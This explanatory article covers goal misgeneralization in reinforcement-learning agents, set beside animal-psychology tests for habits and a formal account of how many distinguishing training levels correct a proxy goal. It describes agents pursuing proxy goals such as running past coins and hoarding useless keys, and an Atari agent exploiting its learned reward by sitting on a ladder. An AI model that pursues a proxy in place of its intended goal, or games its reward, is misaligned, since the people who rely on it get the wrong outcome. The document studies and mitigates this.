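# Training on environments where a habitual means stops paying off

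## What does it mean for a means to stop paying off?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Programs trained this way sometimes learn a behaviour because it led to reward, then continue it in situations where it doesn't. One remedy is to add such situations to the training, so that the behaviour lowers the program's reward and training discourages it. This can be called decorrelating training, because it breaks the correlation between a means, which leads to reward but earns none itself, and the end, which earns the reward.

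The learning program is called the agent. At every time step it observes its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that chooses an action based on the observation. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what has just happened, such as 10 for picking up a coin and 0 for everything else. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. A level is one layout in which the agent plays, such as a particular maze, and a program can generate as many levels as the training needs.

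Training aims to maximize the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The experiments with coins, keys and chests described below all set γ to 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90% of its full value and a reward 500 steps away for about 61%. Wasting time therefore lowers the agent's return, though not by much.

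### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced the video game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin at the far right is the only source of reward. The obstacles in between, some of them moving, kill on contact. A level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 steps. One agent trained on about 2 million different levels. These were too many to memorize, so it had to learn to jump and dodge, but the coin was at the far right in all of them.

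In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this form of CoinRun, then moved the coin to a random spot within reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though the reward in training was correct. In an ordinary breakdown, the agent gets stuck or flails about instead.

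A moved coin often lies in the agent's way, so the agent still picks some up. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with an invisible coin to find out how much of this was luck. The score hardly changed, which suggests that the agent had been bumping into coins rather than steering towards them. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found fewer misses than an agent blind to the coin would make, so the coin may have influenced the agent's path somewhat.

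"Run right" is a guess at what the agent learned. The agent could instead have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which favours the "run right" explanation.

### Keys and Chests

Running right led to the coin because the designers happened to put the coin there, whereas a key is a means to reward under the rules of its game. In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted from an existing one, the agent picks up any key it walks over. If it walks onto a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and one key is used up. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

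"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes agents that were trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

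*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the game on a 13-by-13 grid with fixed numbers of keys and chests, which makes a key's value easy to work out. The ordinary training level has 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test level has 10 keys and 3 chests. With k keys and c chests, the agent can open at most min(k, c) chests. The game ends when the agent has opened that many, or after 128 steps. A chest opened at step s adds γˢ⁻¹ to the return.

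Take a test level, with its 10 keys and 3 chests, and suppose that a direct route picks up three keys and opens the chests at steps 10, 20 and 30. The return is

0.999⁹ + 0.999¹⁹ + 0.999²⁹ ≈ 2.944.

A fourth key opens no chest, so it adds nothing to this sum. If the agent detours d steps to fetch it, the agent opens every remaining chest d steps later, which multiplies the reward from each by γᵈ. A 20-step detour before the first chest multiplies the whole return by 0.980, reducing it to 2.885. The same detour between the second and third chests affects only the last term and reduces the return by about 0.02.

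These losses are small enough that random variation between levels could easily hide them from a learning algorithm. The time limit causes a larger loss. An agent that first fetches all seven spare keys, at 15 steps each, opens two chests at steps 115 and 125 and runs out of time before opening the third. Its return is about 1.78.

Collecting a key early can still be worthwhile. Suppose that picking up a second key on the way delays the first chest by 4 steps but brings the other two forward by 3 steps each. At this discount factor, each step of delay reduces a chest's value by about a thousandth, so the agent gains about six thousandths of a chest and loses four. The correct value of a key depends on how many chests remain, how many keys the agent already holds and how the level is laid out. These factors hardly matter in a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, because every key opens a chest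 and an agent that simply treats keys as good will rarely make a serious mistake.

### Why training cannot tell the means from the end

The designer's intention affects the agent only through the rewards in the levels it plays. If two goals call for the same actions in all of those levels, pursuing either one earns the same return, and nothing in training favours one over the other.

Shah and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve a neural network. An assistant learns a traveller's flight preferences by finding weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. Twice she has taken a non-stop night flight when the alternatives had a stop. The weights +1, −5 and +2 explain both choices just as well. An assistant that settles on those weights will book the most expensive night flight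 it can find once the number of stops no longer decides the choice.

The choice then depends on chance and the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions sooner than others. Langosco and colleagues expect the goal the agent learns to be easier to learn than the intended one, either because it rests on simpler features or because it gives denser feedback. Running right is simple because the agent only has to move in one direction and doesn't need to detect the coin. Collecting keys gives denser feedback than opening chests because the agent picks up keys often, and does so before it gets the reward.

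The training method suggests how density could matter. It keeps a running estimate of the reward still to come and reinforces actions that raise this estimate. If picking up a key has always led to a chest soon afterwards, the estimate rises at the pickup, which reinforces the pickup immediately. To reflect that the tenth key is worthless, the estimate would have to account for the number of chests left, which training on levels full of chests doesn't require.

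Which cue will count as simple is hard to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of other objects. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would take more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

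Brown and Young also found that training order matters. An agent that came to value certain features in a first stage of training continued to value them through a second stage with a different goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the old preference hindered the development of new ones. Designers who add levels late in training may therefore have to overcome a preference the agent has already formed.

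This can happen without a faulty reward, unlike another failure that looks similar from outside. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Its learned reward model gave reward when success was near, so the agent was rewarded for being on the ladder. A better reward function would fix that problem. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, was never rewarded for reaching the wall.

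### Distinguishing levels

"Reach the right-hand end" and "collect keys" are proxy goals. Pursuing a proxy goal leads to much the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal in training, but to different behaviour elsewhere. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce reward, so training there can discourage it.

A CoinRun level with the coin on a ledge halfway along is a distinguishing level. A level with the coin at the far right is not, however hard its obstacles, because the best way to the end is also the best way to the coin. A level whose coin is out of reach is not distinguishing either, since every policy scores zero there. Ordinary variety did not help the CoinRun agents because an agent can train on 2 million levels without meeting one where running right loses reward.

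The word "can" matters in the definition because not every policy that is ideal for the proxy goal has to fall short on the true one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if at least one such policy does. Another policy, just as good at reaching the right-hand end, might happen to pass over the coin and lose nothing. Similarly, a surplus of keys does not guarantee a penalty. If all ten lie on the shortest route past the chests, an agent loses nothing by collecting them all.

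Decorrelating training adds distinguishing levels to the training set. Langosco and colleagues did this with some success by placing the coin at random in a share of their training levels. The method assumes that designers can build such levels and that the reward is still correct in them, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions. The second may fail in practice, because a reward function is most likely to contain mistakes in unusual situations its designer seldom considered.

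### Irrelevant, harmful or useful only sometimes

Designers can make a means irrelevant, harmful, or only sometimes useful. The choice affects how much the agent loses by keeping the habit and what a well-trained agent should do.

Spare keys are irrelevant, and fetching them only wastes time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model asked to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. With the door gone and the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. On average, under 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of the wrong ones went towards the key. A random wrong step would often go that way too, so that figure is less striking than it sounds. The researchers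 had not trained the model on these grids, so its pull towards keys must come from its earlier training or from the prompt, which explained what keys and doors were.

They also built grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Training on grids like these would not correct this, because the key lies on a shortest route, so picking it up doesn't reduce the reward. An agent can learn from reward to leave an irrelevant means alone only if reaching it requires a detour.

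A harmful means produces a much stronger signal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes from game to game. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent followed that partner too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties.

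A good agent would follow its partner at first, take the penalty as a sign that something is wrong, and start to explore for itself. If every partner in the new training levels were misleading, the agent might instead learn to avoid all partners, including the ones that know the way. Shah and colleagues pass on a suggestion to train with a wider range of partners, so that the agent becomes selective about whom it follows.

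An agent should likewise learn to value a means that is useful only sometimes only where it helps. Shah and colleagues built a small grid game in which collecting an apple earns +1 and touching a monster earns -1. A shield earns nothing, but when a monster runs into an agent carrying one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step games, these agents destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they should have focused on apples.

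Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced play after the monsters were gone. They behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps: they collected shields early on, and once the monsters were gone they picked them up about as often as an agent moving at random. While monsters remain, either kind of shield-collector looks sensible. Their behavior differs only once shields are no longer useful. Psychologists use the same principle to test for habits in animals.

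## How can a habit be told apart from an action chosen for its result?

A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it. Psychologists call this a goal-directed action. The press may instead be a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever because presses in that place have so often led to food. A habitual press will continue after it stops bringing food. While the lever works and the rat is hungry, the two kinds of press look the same. To tell them apart, an experimenter changes either the value of the result or the link between the action and the result, then checks whether the behaviour changes too.

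### Outcome devaluation

An outcome devaluation test makes the food unattractive without changing the lever. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual design. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Later they receive pellets without pressing, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them sick and puts them off the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so it has no reason to connect the sickness with the food. Both groups can then press the lever again, but doing so no longer produces anything.

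If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, they must have known that pressing produces pellets and taken the pellets' new value into account. If they press as much as the controls, even though they would refuse a pellet if one arrived, their pressing doesn't depend on what it produces.

The experimenter withholds pellets during the test so that the rat has to rely on what it already knows. If the lever still delivered pellets, each press would have an unpleasant result, and even a rat pressing purely from habit would gradually stop. Without pellets, the rat can only combine two things it learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets make it sick. Both groups will eventually slow down because pressing achieves nothing, so the experimenter must compare the rats that were made sick with the controls.

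*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes another version, which it traces to work by Balleine and Dickinson, in which each animal serves as its own control. The animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then eats as much as it wants of one of them. When the lever and chain are both available but neither delivers food, the animal tends to make less use of the one that had delivered the food it is now full of. Tiredness or a general loss of appetite would reduce both responses.

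Reinforcement learning offers an explanation of why the test works. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* (Khamassi and Humphries, 2012) connects goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning. A model-based learner stores which situation each action leads to, so it can recalculate an action's value when the result changes. A model-free learner stores only how valuable each action has been in each situation. Making the pellet unattractive elsewhere doesn't change the stored value of pressing, so a model-free learner has to press and receive the unattractive pellet before that value changes.

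### When practice produces a habit

Rats usually start out goal-directed and develop habits with practice, but the number of repetitions is a poor guide to when this happens. According to Bouton, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit in rats that have the lever available throughout a long session. In another experiment, the lever worked only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they had an aversion to the pellets.

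The difference seems to depend on how predictable the reward was. In that experiment, about half of the tones passed without a pellet. When the researchers ensured that every tone brought at least one pellet, pressing became a habit, even though the animals made the same number of rewarded presses as a comparison group with the usual uncertainty. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because habits formed with or without the uncertainty when the researchers used the insertion of the lever as the signal instead of a tone.

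### Contingency degradation

A contingency degradation test leaves the reward as attractive as before and changes how much the action contributes to getting it. Contingency, written ΔP, is the probability of a reward after the action minus its probability without the action:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

If a lever delivers food on half of all presses, the contingency is 0.5 when food never comes otherwise and 0 when food comes just as often without a press. Experimenters usually lower the contingency by continuing to reward the action while adding rewards that don't depend on it.

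Biria, Banca and colleagues (2023), in *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour*, used a version for people. In each block of 120 one-second trials, participants could press the space bar or not. A press had a 60% chance of winning 20 pence in every block. Trials without a press paid nothing in the first three blocks, but had a 30% chance of paying in the fourth and a 60% chance in the fifth, so the contingency fell from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0. The sixth block restored the original rule, and the last two repeated the degraded conditions.

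Someone who presses in a fraction f of the trials can expect 120 × (q + f × ΔP) rewards, where q is the probability of a free reward. Each additional press therefore adds ΔP rewards on average. The table shows the expected rewards for someone who always presses and someone who never does. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used the condition in the last row to test for habits.

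| Condition | Reward after a press | Reward without a press | Contingency | Rewards if always pressing | Rewards if never pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 72 | 0 |
| Partly degraded | 60% | 30% | 0.3 | 72 | 36 |
| Fully degraded | 60% | 60% | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Reversed | 60% | 90% | −0.3 | 72 | 108 |

In Biria and colleagues' experiment, 30 healthy volunteers and 31 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed less in the degraded blocks, and the two groups cut back about equally. The researchers treated a smaller reduction as a sign of habit. This measure is doubtful because at a contingency of 0.3, constant pressing still earns twice as much as never pressing. Molinero and colleagues make this objection to earlier studies. If pressing is effortless, a person who wants as much money as possible should keep pressing at full speed as long as the contingency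 is above zero. At zero, pressing neither gains nor loses money, like picking up a useless key that lies on the shortest route. The person loses money by continuing only when the contingency is below zero.

Free rewards could also reduce pressing because an animal is full or busy eating. Experimenters can check for this by using two rewards. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes such a schedule for rats that had learned to earn grain pellets from one lever and chocolate pellets from another. In each second of a session, the first press had a 1-in-20 chance of producing that lever's pellet. Each second without a press had the same chance of bringing a free pellet, always of one flavour. For the lever that earned this flavour, the contingency was 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. The other lever's sessions also included free food, but its contingency with its own pellet was still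 0.05.

Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one's world*, ran a similar test with marmosets, which are small monkeys. The marmosets touched a shape on a screen to earn juice, and sometimes they also got juice for free. They responded less when the free juice was the same kind they were earning, but free juice of a different kind barely changed how much they responded. In one example, the probability of juice was 0.1 per second with a touch and 0.067 without, a difference (or contingency) of about 0.03. Touching therefore still helped a little, but perhaps not enough to be worth the effort.

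Researchers use the name "contingency degradation" for different procedures. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes a test that increases the probability of access to a particular outcome. Pitts, Li and Gourley (2018), in *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice*, delivered free pellets at the rate their mice had earned them the day before, while the mice's nose pokes had no effect. Molinero and colleagues reversed the contingency, so that pressing made a reward less likely. An animal that persists wastes only effort in the procedure used by Pitts and colleagues, but loses rewards when the contingency is reversed.

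An animal can't know that the contingency has changed until it has experienced the new one, so this test, unlike devaluation, always involves some learning. Pitts and colleagues disrupted a growth-factor receptor in part of the frontal cortex of some mice. The first time poking had no effect, these mice kept poking at a high rate, while normal mice cut back. By the third such test, the treated mice had cut back as well. Judged on the first test alone, they would have seemed to be acting from habit, but slow learning explained at least part of their persistence.

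### Omission schedules

On an omission schedule, the reward comes by itself, but a response cancels or delays it. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) combined this schedule with a devaluation test in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured nutrition drink. In the final stage of training, the first press after an interval averaging 30 seconds earned a drink. This stage lasted two days for some mice and seven for others.

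In the devaluation test, each group of mice drank freely for 45 minutes, then spent 10 minutes with a lever that gave no reward. On one day they drank the flavour they had worked for, and on another day a different one. Mice with two days of training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Mice with seven days pressed about as much either way. Researchers often conclude that a group has formed a habit because they find no difference, but small or noisy experiments also tend to show no difference. Here, the two training groups also differed clearly from each other.

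In the hour-long omission test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds, but any lever press restarted the wait. A mouse that never pressed could collect about 180 drinks, while one that pressed at least every 20 seconds would get none. The mice with longer training pressed more and got fewer drinks. They may have been pressing from habit, or they may have been slower to discover the new rule, since a mouse that keeps pressing rarely sees a drink arrive on its own. The researchers therefore gave the mice another 10 minutes with an unrewarded lever the next day, when they could learn nothing new about drinks. The mice with longer training still pressed more, so the hour of omission had changed their behaviour less.

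Manusky and colleagues also used a drug to silence the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, during the tests. Mice with seven days of training then behaved like mice with two days. They responded to the change in the drink's value and pressed less on the omission schedule. Longer training had evidently not destroyed their ability to choose actions for their results.

Omission can also be used to remove a behaviour. *Lesion of striatal patches disrupts habitual behaviors and increases behavioral variability*, which used the same 20-second rule with mice, describes it as a more efficient way to suppress a response than merely withholding the reward. This fits the point that a learner gets a stronger signal when a means does harm than when it has no effect.

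### Why the test failed to detect habits in people

Habits have been much harder to produce in human experiments. Molinero and colleagues designed three experiments to make habits more likely to form, and registered their plans before collecting data. The experiments included 50, 57 and 147 students, who each took part on three days. A shape on the screen showed the student which key to press, and pressing it won coins 60% of the time. One shape appeared in 24 two-minute training blocks and another in only 6. In the test blocks, pressing still won coins 60% of the time, but waiting won them 90% of the time.

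The students adapted about equally well to both shapes. During training they pressed in roughly 90% of the one-second periods. In the test blocks this fell to a little under 40% in the first experiment, just over 60% in the second and about 40% in the third. The rates for the two shapes were within two percentage points of each other every time. In the first test block of the first experiment, students persisted slightly more with the heavily practised shape. The researchers designed the largest experiment to check this tendency, and it disappeared.

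This is good evidence that three days of practice did not affect performance on this test, but it doesn't show that the students had formed no habits. In earlier experiments that Molinero and colleagues discuss, practised responses interfered with people's choices when they had half a second or less to respond, but not when they had four seconds. The test also required the students to withhold a response, which may be easier to control than choosing between two. The students could therefore have formed a habit but suppressed it through deliberate control.

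Persistence is not clear evidence of a habit. Students who continued to press in the test blocks were more likely to believe that pressing still produced coins. Those who believed this were pursuing a goal, but on a mistaken belief. Molinero and colleagues conclude that researchers should show that a test's results change with the amount of practice before using it to compare, say, patients with healthy people.

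Bouton has another explanation for earlier failures to find habits in people. The habits may have formed, but something about the procedure may then have turned the behaviour back into a goal-directed action. In one of the rat experiments, half an hour's unexpected access to a different kind of food pellet just before the test was enough to do this. Rats with a well-established habit then pressed less if they had an aversion to the original pellet, whereas rats that hadn't been given the different pellets did not.

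### Extinction and renewal

Extinction is the gradual disappearance of a response that no longer brings reward. The contingency is zero, as in full degradation, but no free rewards arrive. The response can come back without further training, which suggests that extinction does not simply erase what was learned.

Bouton describes experiments in which rats learn to press a lever in one box, A, and then stop pressing in another box, B, where pressing earns nothing. This second stage is called extinction. The boxes look, smell and feel different. When the rats return to A, they start pressing again, which is called renewal. This pattern is labeled ABA after the places of training, extinction and testing. Researchers have also observed renewal in a third box (ABC), and in a new box after training and extinction in the same one (AAB).

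Renewal in a new box is especially informative because the rat has never earned anything there, so leaving the place where extinction happened seems to be enough to bring the response back. This suggests that during extinction the rat learns something new, largely tied to that place, and keeps what it first learned, which applies more widely. An extinguished response can also return after time passes or after the animal receives a few free rewards.

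Some details of what an animal first learned can survive extinction. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats earned rewards by pressing the middle lever in a row, and most of their mistakes were on the levers next to it. Their presses became more scattered during extinction, but the old pattern briefly reappeared when the rats returned to the original setting.

The effect varies in size and is sometimes absent. *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* reports an average of 4.3 avoidance responses outside the place of extinction and 3.2 inside it. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats that had learned to check a food or drink port at a signal did so less often in a new place than in the place of extinction, the opposite of AAB renewal.

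A response that returns after it has stopped may be a habit or a goal-directed action. Bouton reports that when rats practised a habit of pressing in context A and stopped pressing in context B, the pressing came back as a habit in A. In context C it came back as a goal-directed action, so rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the others. Such habits are context-gated, meaning that they are absent in most situations and return when certain cues are present.

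If neural networks learn in a similar way, an agent that has stopped running right in the levels added to its training could start again in levels that resemble the original ones. A test using only the added levels would miss this, just as testing the rats only in box B would miss their renewed pressing in box A. Determining whether the network still contains the old habit also requires evidence from its internals.

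### Testing an artificial agent

Experimenters withhold rewards from an animal because they can't switch off its learning. They can stop an artificial agent from learning by freezing its network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They can then leave the rewards in place, and the agent's behavior reflects its earlier training. However, an agent with a memory may still adapt within a task while its weights are frozen.

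Some animal tests don't work on an agent whose weights are frozen. A rat learns that pellets have become unpleasant by eating them. The CoinRun agents learned by a model-free method, so if the designer made coins worthless without changing how they look, a frozen agent couldn't detect the change and would behave exactly as before. Nor would it respond to free rewards that it can't observe. A test with frozen weights is therefore informative only if the agent can see what has changed, as when the coin has been moved or the monsters are gone.

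An agent that passes may still not be goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. It could have learned to collect shields only when monsters are visible, without representing what a shield is for. This more refined response to what it sees could fail when a different change makes shields useless.

The designer can then unfreeze the weights and measure how much more training the agent needs before it drops the behaviour. A slow change may reflect a strong habit, a low learning rate or too little exploration. An agent that keeps running right seldom finds out what happens if it does something else. Comparing it with an agent that had less of the original training but the same learning settings would help to show how much of the delay comes from the habit.

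## How much training must break the link between means and end?

In small games, agents have stopped pursuing a proxy goal once between 1% and 10% of their training levels were distinguishing levels. The figure varies with the game, the length of training and how conspicuous the proxy is.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, varying the share of levels in which the coin was randomly placed. Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in 2% of levels (about 2,000) ran past moved coins far less often than agents trained with the coin always at the far right. Larger shares helped further. The researchers didn't test any share between 0 and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

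They counted two kinds of failure separately. On ordinary levels, they recorded how often an agent died or got stuck, as a measure of its skill. On levels with a randomly placed coin, they recorded how often it missed the coin and reached the end. An agent that falls into a pit halfway along also fails to get the coin, but that failure is not evidence about its goal.

An agent can pick up the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues compared the misses with those expected from an agent that can't see the coin. Only a difference between the two is evidence that an agent responds to the coin.

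Shah and colleagues varied the distance instead of the share, placing the coin at random between a chosen point in the level and the far right. They trained ten agents for each setting and tested each on 1,000 levels. Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

The positions seem to have been 10% of the level apart, which would give three possible places in that last stretch and put the coin short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. So this experiment made small changes to most of its training levels, whereas Langosco and colleagues, also using CoinRun, made large changes to a small share of theirs.

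### Small changes helped less in a maze

In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the mice did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

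If the cheese is always placed in a small region near the corner, the mouse can still learn another proxy goal. "Go to the upper right, then look for the cheese" works in every such training level and fails only when the cheese is far away. A level can therefore be distinguishing for one proxy goal but not for another. Moving the cheese three squares from the corner penalizes a mouse that sits there, but not one that searches the surrounding squares. A mouse that goes to the corner first also loses little by its mistake, because it is already close to the cheese.

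The CoinRun agents of Shah and colleagues could have learned a similar rule, such as running to the last fifth of the level and only then looking for the coin. They didn't, and their training favored neither that rule nor the one they learned. The two experiments used different games, networks and learning algorithms, so it is hard to say why the small changes were enough in one but not the other.

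### The formal definition

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a mathematical account of how a proxy goal can survive training that includes some distinguishing levels. Write V(π; θ) for the return that policy π can expect in level θ. An agent's regret in a level is the best return possible there minus the return the agent gets. The definitions compare policies that are best for the proxy goal with policies that are best for the true one:

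- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal has zero regret under the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal has a regret greater than C under the true goal.

The number C sets how large the loss from the mistake has to be. If C is 0, every level belongs to one group or the other. If C is larger, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there causes a loss, but one no larger than C.

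Regret can differ widely between policies that serve the proxy goal equally well. Suppose the proxy goal is to reach the corner once, and the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there never gets the cheese, so it loses the whole return. A mouse that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese does just as well on the proxy goal. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a detour of 40 steps, this mouse loses about 4% of the return.

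The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment, where β is larger than α. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0 and β was close to 1.

### Why a small share may not be enough

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Let ε be the optimization error, meaning that training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Returns are scaled between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these near-optimal policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and its return there is more than β × C below the best.

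The proof builds such a policy one level at a time, which is possible because the policy can observe which level it is in. In each distinguishing level, it follows the proxy goal in a way that costs more than C. Everywhere else, it also follows the proxy goal, but this costs nothing by definition. Its regret in training is therefore

α × (average regret in distinguishing levels) + (1 − α) × 0 ≤ α ≤ ε.

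The first inequality holds because no policy can lose more than 1 in a level.

For example, let α be 0.02 and ε be 0.05. Suppose the best policy earns 0.95 in every level, while a policy that follows the proxy goal earns 0.95 in ordinary levels and nothing in distinguishing ones. The proxy policy averages 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 in training, which is 0.019 below the best and well within the error of 0.05. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the proxy policy earns nothing.

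When α is 0, the theorem applies even if ε is 0. Perfect optimization can't rule out the proxy goal if no training level penalizes it.

The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. The policy that always goes for the coin is also within ε of the best, and so are policies with different faults, such as one that fails in another 2% of levels for reasons unrelated to coins. Which of them training finds depends on the learner's inductive bias, and the theorem makes no assumptions about that. The theorem is therefore compatible with 2% having been enough in CoinRun, whatever the optimization error was. Designers can't use the theorem to choose a share in advance, because they seldom know ε.

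### The cost of a mistake

Raising α above ε doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids the proxy goal either. The calculation above assumed that a policy following the proxy goal loses everything in distinguishing levels. If it loses only L on average, its regret in training is α × L. An optimization error of ε rules out this policy only when α × L is greater than ε, so α must exceed ε/L.

The Keys and Chests examples from earlier show how much this matters. A level in which the agent can open three chests has a maximum return of just under 3, so dividing the losses by 3 puts them on the right scale. Fetching all seven spare keys reduced the return from 2.944 to about 1.78, a scaled loss of 0.39. One 20-step detour before the first chest reduced the return from 2.944 to 2.885, a scaled loss of 0.02. The table shows the share of distinguishing levels needed to rule out each policy when ε is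 0.05.

| Behaviour in distinguishing levels | Average loss L | Share needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the whole return | 1 | more than 5% |
| Fetches all seven spare keys | 0.39 | more than 13% |
| Loses a tenth of the return | 0.1 | more than 50% |
| Makes one 20-step detour for a key | 0.02 | no share is enough |

In the last row, even an agent trained only on distinguishing levels could keep the habit and still be within 0.05 of the best return. Designers could increase the return lost to the mistake, for example by putting spare keys farther away or shortening the time limit. They could also train for longer to reduce ε.

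### Thresholds in three grid games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how large the share of distinguishing levels had to be in three games on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and anywhere in distinguishing ones. In Cheese on a Dish, a mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, which sits on a dish in ordinary levels. Distinguishing levels separate the two, and touching the dish ends the game. The third game is Keys and Chests.

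The researchers trained agents by domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents at 0% and 100%. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents kept pursuing the proxy goal until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough.

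Low scores alone could have meant that the agents were bad at unfamiliar levels, so the researchers also scored them on the proxy goals. Agents that did poorly on the true goal were still good at ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the researchers counted the keys an agent was carrying, since carrying more than three is pointless with only three chests.

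The actual shares of distinguishing levels were slightly lower than the stated ones. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels counted as distinguishing, so the agent could learn nothing about the goal from them.

The researchers didn't test why the dish needed a smaller share than the corner, but the rules of the games may explain it. A mouse that touches the dish first loses its chance of any reward, while a mouse that goes to the corner first can still go on to the cheese. An agent that partly follows the proxy goal therefore tends to lose more reward in the dish game, which gives training a stronger signal to correct it.

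### A more conspicuous proxy

The agent receives each grid as a stack of layers, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. In the main dish experiment, the dish had six identical layers. The extra copies added no information, but they made the dish easier for the network to detect. Without them, the way the game presents the objects would favour neither the cheese nor the dish.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues represented the dish with a single layer, domain randomization was fairly resistant to the proxy goal, even with small shares of distinguishing levels. Adding copies of that layer made domain randomization considerably more likely to fail. The rewards and layouts stayed the same, so an agent lost just as much reward by choosing the dish. The copies must have made "go to the dish" easier to learn.

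This is useful evidence because the condition in Theorem 1, α ≤ ε, doesn't depend on how the agent perceives the level. Two designers could use the same game, rewards and share of distinguishing levels, and still get different results because one agent's camera shows the proxy more clearly.

### Longer training

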